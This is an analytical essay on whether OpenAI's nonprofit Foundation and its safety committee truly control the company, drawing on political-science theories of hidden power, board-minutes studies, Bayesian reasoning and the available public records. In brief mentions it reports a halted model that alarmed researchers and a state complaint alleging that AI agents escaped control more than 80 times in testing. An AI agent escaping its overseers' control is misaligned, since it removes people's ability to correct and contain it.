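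The absence of open disputes between the Foundation's board and the company's board is almost worthless as evidence about control. In January 2026 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so an open dispute would have required the same people to vote differently on each board. We would expect no such disputes whether control was real or nominal. The shared directors could still have fought with Altman and his executives, so the absence of visible conflict between them is more informative.

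In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz imagined a soldier who halts at an armed sentry's order only because he believes in obeying sentries. Like Dahl's drivers, he would have done the same anyway, so his obedience doesn't show whether the sentry could stop an intruder. OpenAI's managers may have been in the soldier's position in September 2026, when they halted a model whose behaviour had alarmed their own researchers.

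### Anticipated reactions, in both directions

Carl Friedrich, another political scientist, described in the 1930s what he called the rule of anticipated reactions. His example was Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked in private how much public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe could recall only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced a change. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked the main effect. Officials discussed almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to a policy, and because they usually guessed right, they rarely had to reverse one.

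Defenders of OpenAI's board could make the same point about safeguards that managers add before the safety committee meets.

But Friedrich's rule applies only when observers can trace at least one reversal to a person or group. It then infers that this person or group probably influences many other decisions too. The most conspicuous reversal at OpenAI was Altman's return, which staff and investors forced on the board. Observers can also trace the retreat from the December 2024 restructuring plan at least partly to two attorneys general. By Friedrich's reasoning, OpenAI's directors probably think hard about how employees, investors and regulators will react before they do anything. The best evidence of this kind for the board's own influence is the two requests for a delay, but they concern release dates, not lobbying or advertising.

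Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that anticipation can also make a weak party look strong. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept may see all of them become law, but that does not show he has power over Congress. Kolter described the safety committee as having met no pushback, but it would also have met none if it had asked only for delays management was willing to grant.

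The two had argued more broadly in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that researchers who study only open decisions miss the power to keep an issue from coming up at all. They later called this nondecision-making, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues. *Bacharach and Baratz, Two Faces of Power* (2007), a class blog's summary of the essay, includes their example of a professor who goes to a meeting ready to raise a problem but stays quiet because he sees that the issue may lack support and that raising it would be against his own interest.

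An OpenAI director could be in the same position over advertising. She might think it is bad for the mission but say nothing, because most of her fellow nonprofit directors also sit on the company's board and the memorandum doesn't give the nonprofit a veto over advertising. Her disagreement would then not appear in the minutes.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the idea lumps together issues that someone covertly suppresses and issues that an institution's general bias keeps out, and that it does not help empirical research. The objection also applies to anticipated reactions. Anyone can credit the board with every bad product OpenAI never launched, or blame management for every objection no director raised, and neither claim can be refuted if there are no limits on when to make it.

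According to Bachrach and Baratz, a threat changes what someone does only under certain conditions. The person must know what the other side expects of them, regard the threatened penalty as a loss, care more about that loss than about what they would give up by complying, and believe the other side would carry out the threat.

Model releases meet these conditions fairly well. Managers know that the committee wants adequate safeguards, a halted launch would hurt them, and the committee can order one without removing anyone. Commercial decisions mostly do not meet the conditions. The board has not publicly said which products it would object to, and its main power is to replace directors, after which the new directors would have to act against Altman. The events of November 2023 made that threat less believable. It is therefore plausible that managers anticipate the safety committee's reaction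 to a dangerous model, but much less plausible that fear of the nonprofit board shapes OpenAI's pricing, advertising or lobbying.

### The dispute over Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Political scientists have argued at length about a case in which the overseer, Congress, seldom intervened. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, sued the largest oil and cereal companies and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. Congress held few hearings on the agency and examined its budgets and appointments only superficially. By 1979 most observers thought the FTC had escaped Congress's control. That year the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped several of the agency's projects.

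Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, argued that Congress had been in control all along. A shorter version published a year earlier, *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, explains how an overseer could exercise control without being noticed. Congressional committees rewarded helpful agencies with money, influenced appointments, and had staff who monitored agencies informally. Hearings were a "club behind the door" for agencies that misbehaved. The better the threat of hearings worked, the fewer Congress would need to hold, so a shortage of hearings was consistent with both complete control and no control.

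Because the lack of visible conflict could not show whether Congress controlled the FTC, Weingast and Moran looked for evidence that would differ depending on the answer. If Congress was in control, the agency's behaviour should follow the preferences of the senators who oversaw it. Weingast and Moran measured those preferences with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores legislators' votes. These ratings alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC issues.

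They then compared the scores with the FTC's cases from 1964 to 1976. When the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the agency was more liberal, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a new law on honest lending and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses.

The subcommittee also changed abruptly after the 1976 election. Only two of its six members in 1977 had served on it before. Between 1977 and 1979 its average score fell from 57 to 26, while the Senate's average fell only from 46 to 38. On this reading, the FTC had been doing what the old subcommittee wanted, and the new members used the 1979 hearings to change its course.

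The political scientist Terry Moe published a reply in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a page of unsigned student notes, he thought the theory showed how Congress might control an agency but gave no reason to expect that it did. It was unclear whether the FTC was supposed to follow the wishes of the subcommittee, the full Senate or the majority party, so it was also unclear what would count as a test.

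He also doubted that Congress's threats have much force. New laws are hard to pass, so an agency doesn't need to fear them much. If an agency enforces a law too weakly, cutting its budget would only weaken enforcement further. Presidents choose the commissioners, and Congress usually accepts their choices.

As evidence, Moe gave a different history of the same agency. Politicians had long used the FTC to find jobs for their supporters. After a critical report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed these employees and turned the FTC into an active regulator. Congress went along, though many members resisted losing the jobs. If Moe's history is right, Weingast and Moran credited the subcommittee with a change that the president had started.

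Moe also argued that Weingast and Moran's statistical results were spurious. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran* agrees that the 1983 statistics had serious problems, and notes that the two redid the analysis with a third author in 1986. A later law article, *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight hearings have a significant effect on agencies because they carry an implicit threat of legislation. That supports the idea that a threat can influence an agency without being carried out, but hearings are visible, so it doesn't show that Congress controls agencies it never questions in public.

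Weingast and Moran's method was better than their conclusion. They admitted that a lack of visible conflict didn't show who was in control, so they found an independent measure of what the overseers wanted and checked whether the agency's behaviour followed it. Nobody can yet do this for OpenAI, because its directors don't cast public votes that a pressure group could score. Moe's main objection would also be even harder to answer for OpenAI. Staff, investors, two attorneys general and the White House have all changed its plans or tried to, and any of them could have caused a change that seems to come from the board, as Nixon could have at the FTC.

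### How often boards oppose a chief executive

Public Citizen's first premise depends on the assumption that a board in control restrains its managers reasonably often. The best evidence on how often boards do this comes from *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013), which uses the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes cover one year for each company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 decisions or updates (detailed in an earlier version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011). Schwartz-Ziv classified all 4,758 pages herself.

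The boards voted against the chief executive's proposal in 0.9% of cases and partly departed from it in another 1.5%, for a total of 2.5% after rounding. The total was 1% on business issues and 4.5% on staffing and benefits. At these rates, an average company's board would reject all or part of a chief executive's proposal two or three times a year.

In 63% of meetings, these boards voted differently from the chief executive's proposal, asked for more information, or took an initiative of their own. But in 99% of cases they had only one option to accept or reject. By Kolter's account, the safety committee also asked questions far more often than it formally objected.

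A vote to approve can hide a board's disagreement. At two of the companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too large. One board demanded cuts and did not approve the budget as proposed. The other approved it after the chief executive said he regarded the directors' interference as close to a vote of no confidence. Anyone counting votes would have recorded the second case as agreement, although the board had backed down. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive once and then had to take him back, so he could probably use the same tactic very effectively.

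The minutes also showed that some boards had power outsiders could not have recognised. Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were doing so, and in at least two of those cases the board had forced out someone who appeared to leave by choice. One was a young chief executive who won new projects but ran daily operations badly and stopped reporting the worsening figures to the board. The directors told him several times that he was not the right person for the job, and he found another one. The company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Outsiders can miss even the forced removal of a chief executive, so the lack of a visible override is weak evidence that a board has no power.

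The comparison with OpenAI has limits. The state fully owned nine of the eleven companies, and the law barred their chief executives from sitting on the board, whereas Altman sits on both of OpenAI's boards. The 2.5% figure includes routine business, so it doesn't measure how often the directors won when they strongly disagreed. The minutes also leave out whatever directors and managers settled in private before a meeting. Journalists pay far more attention to OpenAI than to an Israeli state company, so a similar forced departure would be harder to hide at OpenAI.

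### Twenty disagreements and no visible override

An invented example shows how much the absence of visible conflict should change a reader's mind. In it, the reader starts with even odds that the board has real control, and the board and management have seriously disagreed 20 times since November 2023. The disagreements in the example are independent, and outsiders never see a board with nominal control override management.

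Suppose outsiders would see a controlling board override management in 3% of disagreements. The chance of seeing no override in 20 disagreements is then 0.97^20, or 54%. If the board's control is only nominal, that chance is 100%. Seeing no override therefore lowers the probability of real control from 50% to 0.54 / (0.54 + 1), or about 35%. If outsiders would see an override in 20% of disagreements instead, the chance of seeing none is only 1.2%, and the probability of real control falls to about 1%.

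The gap between 35% and 1% may have nothing to do with how strong the board is. In the table below, a controlling board always wins 30% of the disagreements, or about six of the 20, and only the share of those wins that outsiders hear about changes.

| Share of the board's victories that become public | Visible overrides per disagreement | Chance of seeing none in 20 | Belief in real control, starting from 50% |
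|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| One in ten | 3% | 54% | 35% |
| One in three | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Two in three | 20% | 1.2% | 1% |

Public Citizen's conclusion follows if OpenAI is like the last row, and most of its force disappears if OpenAI is like the second.

Treating the disagreements as independent makes the silence look more informative than it is, because one confidentiality policy could hide all 20. Suppose there is a 50% chance that secrecy at OpenAI is perfect and a 50% chance that outsiders would see an override in 20% of disagreements. The chance of seeing nothing under a controlling board is then about 51%, and the reader's probability that the board is in control should be 34% instead of 1%.

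The number of disagreements is also a guess. If there were only five, and overrides were visible in 20% of them, the reader should end at 25%. If the two sides have never seriously disagreed, the absence of visible conflict is not evidence.

OpenAI probably belongs in different rows for different subjects. Reporters learned about Altman's failed proposal to invest in Helion and about GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it was holding the model back. They would very likely hear if directors cancelled a large contract or a popular product over Altman's objections. The safety committee works more quietly, and the public might still not know about its two requests for a delay without Musk's lawsuit.

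The absence of visible conflict is therefore stronger evidence against the board's power over large commercial decisions than against its power over the terms of a release. Even for commercial decisions, this evidence is weaker after October 2025, because the restructuring left most of them to the company's own board and so gave the nonprofit fewer disputes to win or lose.

### Signs that would separate the explanations

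If managers anticipate the board's reactions, they should drop some plans shortly before directors would have voted on them. The informative cases are plans that still made commercial sense and had already taken up money or staff time. OpenAI's decision to pause its "adult mode" would count as such a case only if managers had dropped the product after hearing the safety committee's questions.

The Israeli budgets are also a reason to look for the opposite pattern, in which directors anticipate Altman's reaction. Directors who repeatedly raise an objection and then drop it when he insists fit this pattern, and their record would show just as little open conflict.

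Weingast and Moran tested for control by looking at what happened when an overseeing body's membership changed. If OpenAI's board matters, the company's conduct should shift in the direction new directors favour after they join. The FTC was a fairly clean case because an election, not the agency, had changed the subcommittee's membership. But OpenAI's directors, who include Altman, choose their own successors. If the board appoints someone with commercial experience and the company then becomes more commercial, the appointment may be a result of the new direction rather than its cause.

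Christiano's appointment is a better test of a director's influence than most, because he published his views when he joined, but management had already begun pausing its training runs by then. His influence would be easier to see if the company now adopted a costly safeguard that he favoured and its managers had previously rejected.

A shock is useful when it gives the board and management conflicting incentives. The break-in at Hugging Face did not clearly do that, since it gave both of them reasons to be careful. Suppose a competitor releases a much better model while OpenAI has one of similar ability that still fails a safety test. Managers who shared the board's aims would keep waiting without an instruction. Managers who had held back only because they expected the board to refuse would now ask for an exception, because they had more to gain. The directors would then have to refuse,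 and the dispute would be too large to keep secret for long. A captured board would find the exception reasonable, and a board that nobody had told would learn about the launch from the news.

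## Which records could show who decides

To tell whether the nonprofit board or management prevailed in a dispute, an outsider would need to know what management planned before the directors saw the plan, how the directors responded, and what the company then did. OpenAI's files probably contain most of this information, which would likely answer most of the questions outsiders argue about, but very little of it is public.

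| Record | What readers could learn from it | Who can read it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the nonprofit board and safety committee | Who proposed what, and who gave way | Directors, and any court or regulator that can compel them | Unpublished |
| The safety committee's contract with the company | Which actions need the committee's approval | California's attorney general | Unpublished |
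| The company's yearly report on its mission | Whatever the company chooses to include | Everyone | None known |
| Meetings with California's attorney general | Answers to the state's questions | The attorney general's office | Contents private |
| 21-day notices | Plans to change who controls the company, or its mission | The attorney general's office | No triggering event known by September |
| Share-sale prospectus | Share rights, insiders' dealings, major contracts | Federal regulators now, everyone before a sale | Confidential draft filed in June |
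| Reports under California's AI law | Risk assessments and serious incidents | Partly the public, partly state officials | A watchdog alleges gaps |
| Work by outside assessors and auditors | Whether safeguards work | OpenAI, and the public if they publish | Four assessors named; auditors due by 31 December |
| Lawsuit and investigation files | Emails, minutes and sworn testimony | The parties, and the public if a case reaches trial | Several open |

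### What the memorandum makes OpenAI hand over

Minutes would be the most direct evidence, but no rule requires OpenAI to publish them. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a corporation's minutes, which could help the company's shareholders see what its board did, but the Foundation has no shareholders. The Foundation's yearly tax return is public, but on it a charity reports only whether it keeps minutes of its board and committee meetings, not what is in them. The return is more useful for figures such as the Foundation's grants, which totaled roughly $41 million in 2025 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Future returns will also give the number of employees, a rough check on whether the Foundation is hiring anyone who could help it oversee the company.

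The memorandum requires that the California Attorney General promptly receive the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and any material amendment to it. The contract could show whether a launch needs the committee's vote or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The difference matters for part-time directors because, under the second rule, a committee that hadn't been briefed would approve a launch by default. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about this right, including whether it still existed. Even the full contract would show only what the committee is allowed to do, not whether it uses that power.

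Public records requests are unlikely to produce the contract soon. When Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition of nonprofits, sent the attorney general a request, his office replied that it was investigating OpenAI (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). California officials can generally withhold the files of an open investigation.

The company must also publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward its mission. The company writes this report, rather than the Foundation. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that the board of a public benefit corporation has wide discretion over the contents of such a report. The first report should have appeared around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, though the memorandum does not give an exact date. OpenAI had not published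 it by September and does not seem to have done so since.

Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the report, including when the safety committee has used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents, and whether the nonprofit board has its own lawyers. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) offers a partial model because it ends with commentary from the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors. But its five main chapters cover goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits, not who made which decision. OpenAI could go further by giving Zico Kolter's safety committee a chapter that management does not edit.

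The attorney general can ask questions in private. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material weakening of its special shares. He can hire experts to review the proposed change at the Foundation's expense.

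These notices can record only approvals, because the Foundation has to send one when it is about to consent. If the nonprofit board refused a merger that management wanted, the refusal would be strong evidence of control, but the board would not have to send a notice.

### What a share sale would make public

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had not decided on timing. A company can normally keep such a draft private until about two weeks before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

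The filing may be the public's best chance to see the safety committee's contract. SEC rules generally require a company to attach any contract with a major shareholder named in the prospectus, unless the contract is immaterial, and the Foundation would be one of those shareholders. The Support and Services Agreement, which covers the Foundation's claim on the company's staff and research, could become public in the same way, though OpenAI might black out parts of both documents.

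Catherine Bracy of TechEquity and her co-author Orson Aguilar want the SEC to delay the sale until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. They point out that no charity of this type has ever taken a company it controls public. They also worry about an SEC proposal to require less disclosure from higher-valued companies, which would include OpenAI.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests what OpenAI's might leave out. Stokel-Walker found it unclear who at Anthropic has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Companies write prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so OpenAI could warn investors that the Foundation might delay a product but not disclose whether it ever had.

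If OpenAI went public, it would have to report a company director's departure within four business days and describe any disagreement with the company that led the director to resign. Such filings are one reason Hershey's board changes of November 2007 are well documented. But the rule would not cover Kolter or Paul Christiano, the two directors with the most freedom to object, because they sit only on the Foundation's board.

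### Safety reports, assessors and auditors

SB 53, a California AI safety law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

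These assessments cover what a model might do, so they would show little about who approved it. A missing assessment could show more, because the safety committee could insist that OpenAI publish it before launching the model. If the committee insisted and OpenAI launched anyway, that would be evidence against real control. The public does not know whether the committee raised the matter.

On 16 November OpenAI named four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for interviewing employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. The assessors could learn who demanded a particular safeguard, but they are assigned to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not the relationship between the two boards.

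OpenAI and five other companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could compare the committee's decisions with what the company did next, if the standards or its contract with OpenAI includes that task.

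### What the Musk trial revealed and what it left undecided

The trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit produced better evidence about the board than anything OpenAI has published voluntarily. Kolter disclosed his committee's two requests for a delay only when he had to testify under oath.

He also confirmed that the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. For several months after the restructuring, the safety committee therefore had no full-time Foundation staff to check what the company told it. It may have used outside advisers or borrowed company employees, but those employees would still have had managers at the company.

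Bret Taylor was also asked in his testimony whether the nonprofit had people dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain treats this description as worrying because the nonprofit is supposed to oversee safety. But Taylor was answering a question about research, and a board can supervise researchers without employing any. His answer is better evidence that the committee depends on the company for information than that it defers to the company.

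Lawyers also obtained documents not written for the public, including Greg Brockman's journal from OpenAI's early years. But lawyers look for what helps their clients, and the trial left out much of the evidence needed to test the board's control, such as what management had wanted before each delay.

The verdict on 18 May 2026 is not evidence about whether the nonprofit controls the company. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the nine jurors answered only the first question on their form, deciding that Musk had brought his claims too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its answer.

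Each side claimed more from the verdict than the jury had decided. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" and said OpenAI was in fact a mission-driven nonprofit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, correctly answered that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", but he also believed he would have won on that claim, which the verdict doesn't support either. The jury could have found the lawsuit late whether the board's control was real or nominal, so the verdict isn't evidence of either. Molo planned to appeal, but he would first have to overturn the finding on timing.

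Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case before trial on the same question of timing, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. If she had ruled for OpenAI then, the public would probably never have heard this testimony from Kolter.

### The lawsuits and inquiries still open

California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Both the Foundation and the company are defendants, so the state can seek the nonprofit board's minutes as well as management's emails.

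The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The committee's minutes could show how many of those incidents the directors heard about and how quickly. If they heard about only five, they could hardly have controlled the response to the rest.

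The case may never produce that count. The complaint groups the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", and the state could prove that OpenAI misled the public without showing which of them made the decisions. The Foundation's defence could reveal more. It would accept more of the blame for what went wrong if it argued that its committee supervised the tests closely, but it would weaken its claim to be in control if it argued that the company ran them without telling the directors. Either argument would be fairly credible because it would damage the Foundation's own position.

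The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. This is one side's account of a dispute. If it is accurate, the attorney general's regular meetings with OpenAI are a weak substitute for publishing the records, because he has struggled to get documents even when he could demand them.

Musk's case took about 21 months from filing to verdict. At the same pace, California's case would finish in August 2028. A settlement could come sooner and leave most of the documents private.

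Other investigators have mostly asked about consumers. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general demanded documents on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and company policies in June 2026. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded records of safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The advertising documents might happen to show whether a director ever objected to a commercial product. The House Oversight Committee's request for the audit committee's records bears more directly on control, because it concerns how directors handled Sam Altman's investments. Congressional committees often publish the records they receive, while the Federal Trade Commission usually keeps them confidential.

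### The advocates' report card

Because so little evidence is available, advocates have started grading OpenAI on what is public. *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026) compares OpenAI's first year after the restructuring with its duties under the law and the memorandum. It concludes that on nonprofit control, OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" but "not the intent".

Most of the evidence for that verdict is about structure: how many directors sit on both boards, when Christiano joined, and which insiders own shares in OpenAI's business partners. The deals with those partners are evidence of conduct, but the card does not establish what the directors did about them. Its entry on nonprofit control also omits Kolter's testimony about the two delays. Not For Private Gain, which also criticizes OpenAI, relied on that testimony to mark the committee's power to require safeguards as "compliant".

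According to the card, overlapping boards meant it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. On that view, the directors' behaviour could hardly affect the verdict, because nine of the eleven would still sit on both boards even if the safety committee had blocked two profitable launches over Altman's objections.

The overlap is a good reason to start with low confidence in the nonprofit's control. A score should then change based on what the directors do. The card is more useful for checking promises, and it fairly credits OpenAI with appointing a second director who is not on the company's board.

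California's attorney general could make a better-informed assessment because he can obtain records that the people who wrote the card cannot. Eyes on OpenAI has asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance protects it against conflicts of interest, according to the Economic Security Project.

### A yearly disclosure on one page

OpenAI could let the public check how much control the safety committee has without naming a model or describing what it can do. Publishing six items would be enough. The example entries here are invented.

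| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases and training runs the committee reviewed, and those it did not | 12 reviewed, 1 not | Whether management brings decisions to the committee |
| Changes the committee required that were missing from management's written plan | 5 | Attribution |
| Delays the committee requested, by length | 2 under two weeks, 1 of two to eight weeks | Cost |
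| Written disagreements with management, and who prevailed | 4: committee 3, management 1 | Divergence |
| Committee decisions that the company reversed or weakened within six months | 0 | Whether decisions lasted |
| Serious safety incidents, and the typical time before the committee heard | 9 incidents, 3 days | Whether the directors were informed |

The fourth item is the most important. It would work only if management recorded its recommendation before the committee gave its view. Not For Private Gain's list covers much of the rest but doesn't specifically include the disputes the committee lost. Without those, readers could not tell a strong committee from one that reported only its successes.

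Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee with real control wins 70% of its recorded disagreements and a committee with nominal control wins 20%. Winning three of four disagreements would then be about 16 times as likely under real control as under nominal control, and would raise a reader's confidence in real control from 50% to 94%. Winning only one of four would lower it from 50% to 16%. A year without disagreements should leave it at 50%.

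The committee should publish the figures itself, and an outside auditor should check them against the minutes. The figures would not cover commercial decisions, so the nonprofit board could add how often it had refused consent to a transaction and how often it had removed or declined to reappoint a company director.

### How the counts could mislead

Managers could stage the results. They could set a launch date three weeks earlier than they really intended so that the committee could "delay" it, or leave out a safeguard so that the committee could demand it. An auditor could catch crude attempts by checking engineering schedules, computing reservations and messages to customers, but would find it much harder to catch a manager who habitually proposes optimistic dates.

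Even a small chance of staging weakens the evidence. In the example above, suppose there is a 10% chance that managers facing a powerless committee would arrange for it to win three disputes out of four. The likelihood ratio for that record falls from 16 to about 3.3, and the reader's probability that the committee has real power should be 77% instead of 94%. The disclosure would still be worth having, but readers should give more weight to long delays and expensive changes, because managers can't stage those without real losses.

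Managers who know that someone is counting written disputes could also hide disagreements by phoning a director first and submitting only what the committee will accept. Directors might feel pressure to start a dispute just so they don't report zero. A committee that settles problems early would have few disputes to report, so the page should also count the changes the committee required.

Secrecy is a smaller problem, but outsiders might match a delay to a particular model because OpenAI releases few major ones. Reporting the length of each delay as a range and waiting six months to publish would make this harder.

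The Foundation's lawyers would probably raise the most serious practical objection, which is that every recorded warning that management overrode could become evidence against the Foundation while California is suing it. OpenAI could instead show the figures privately to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could then publicly confirm only whether the company had ever carried out a committee decision that went against management's written advice.
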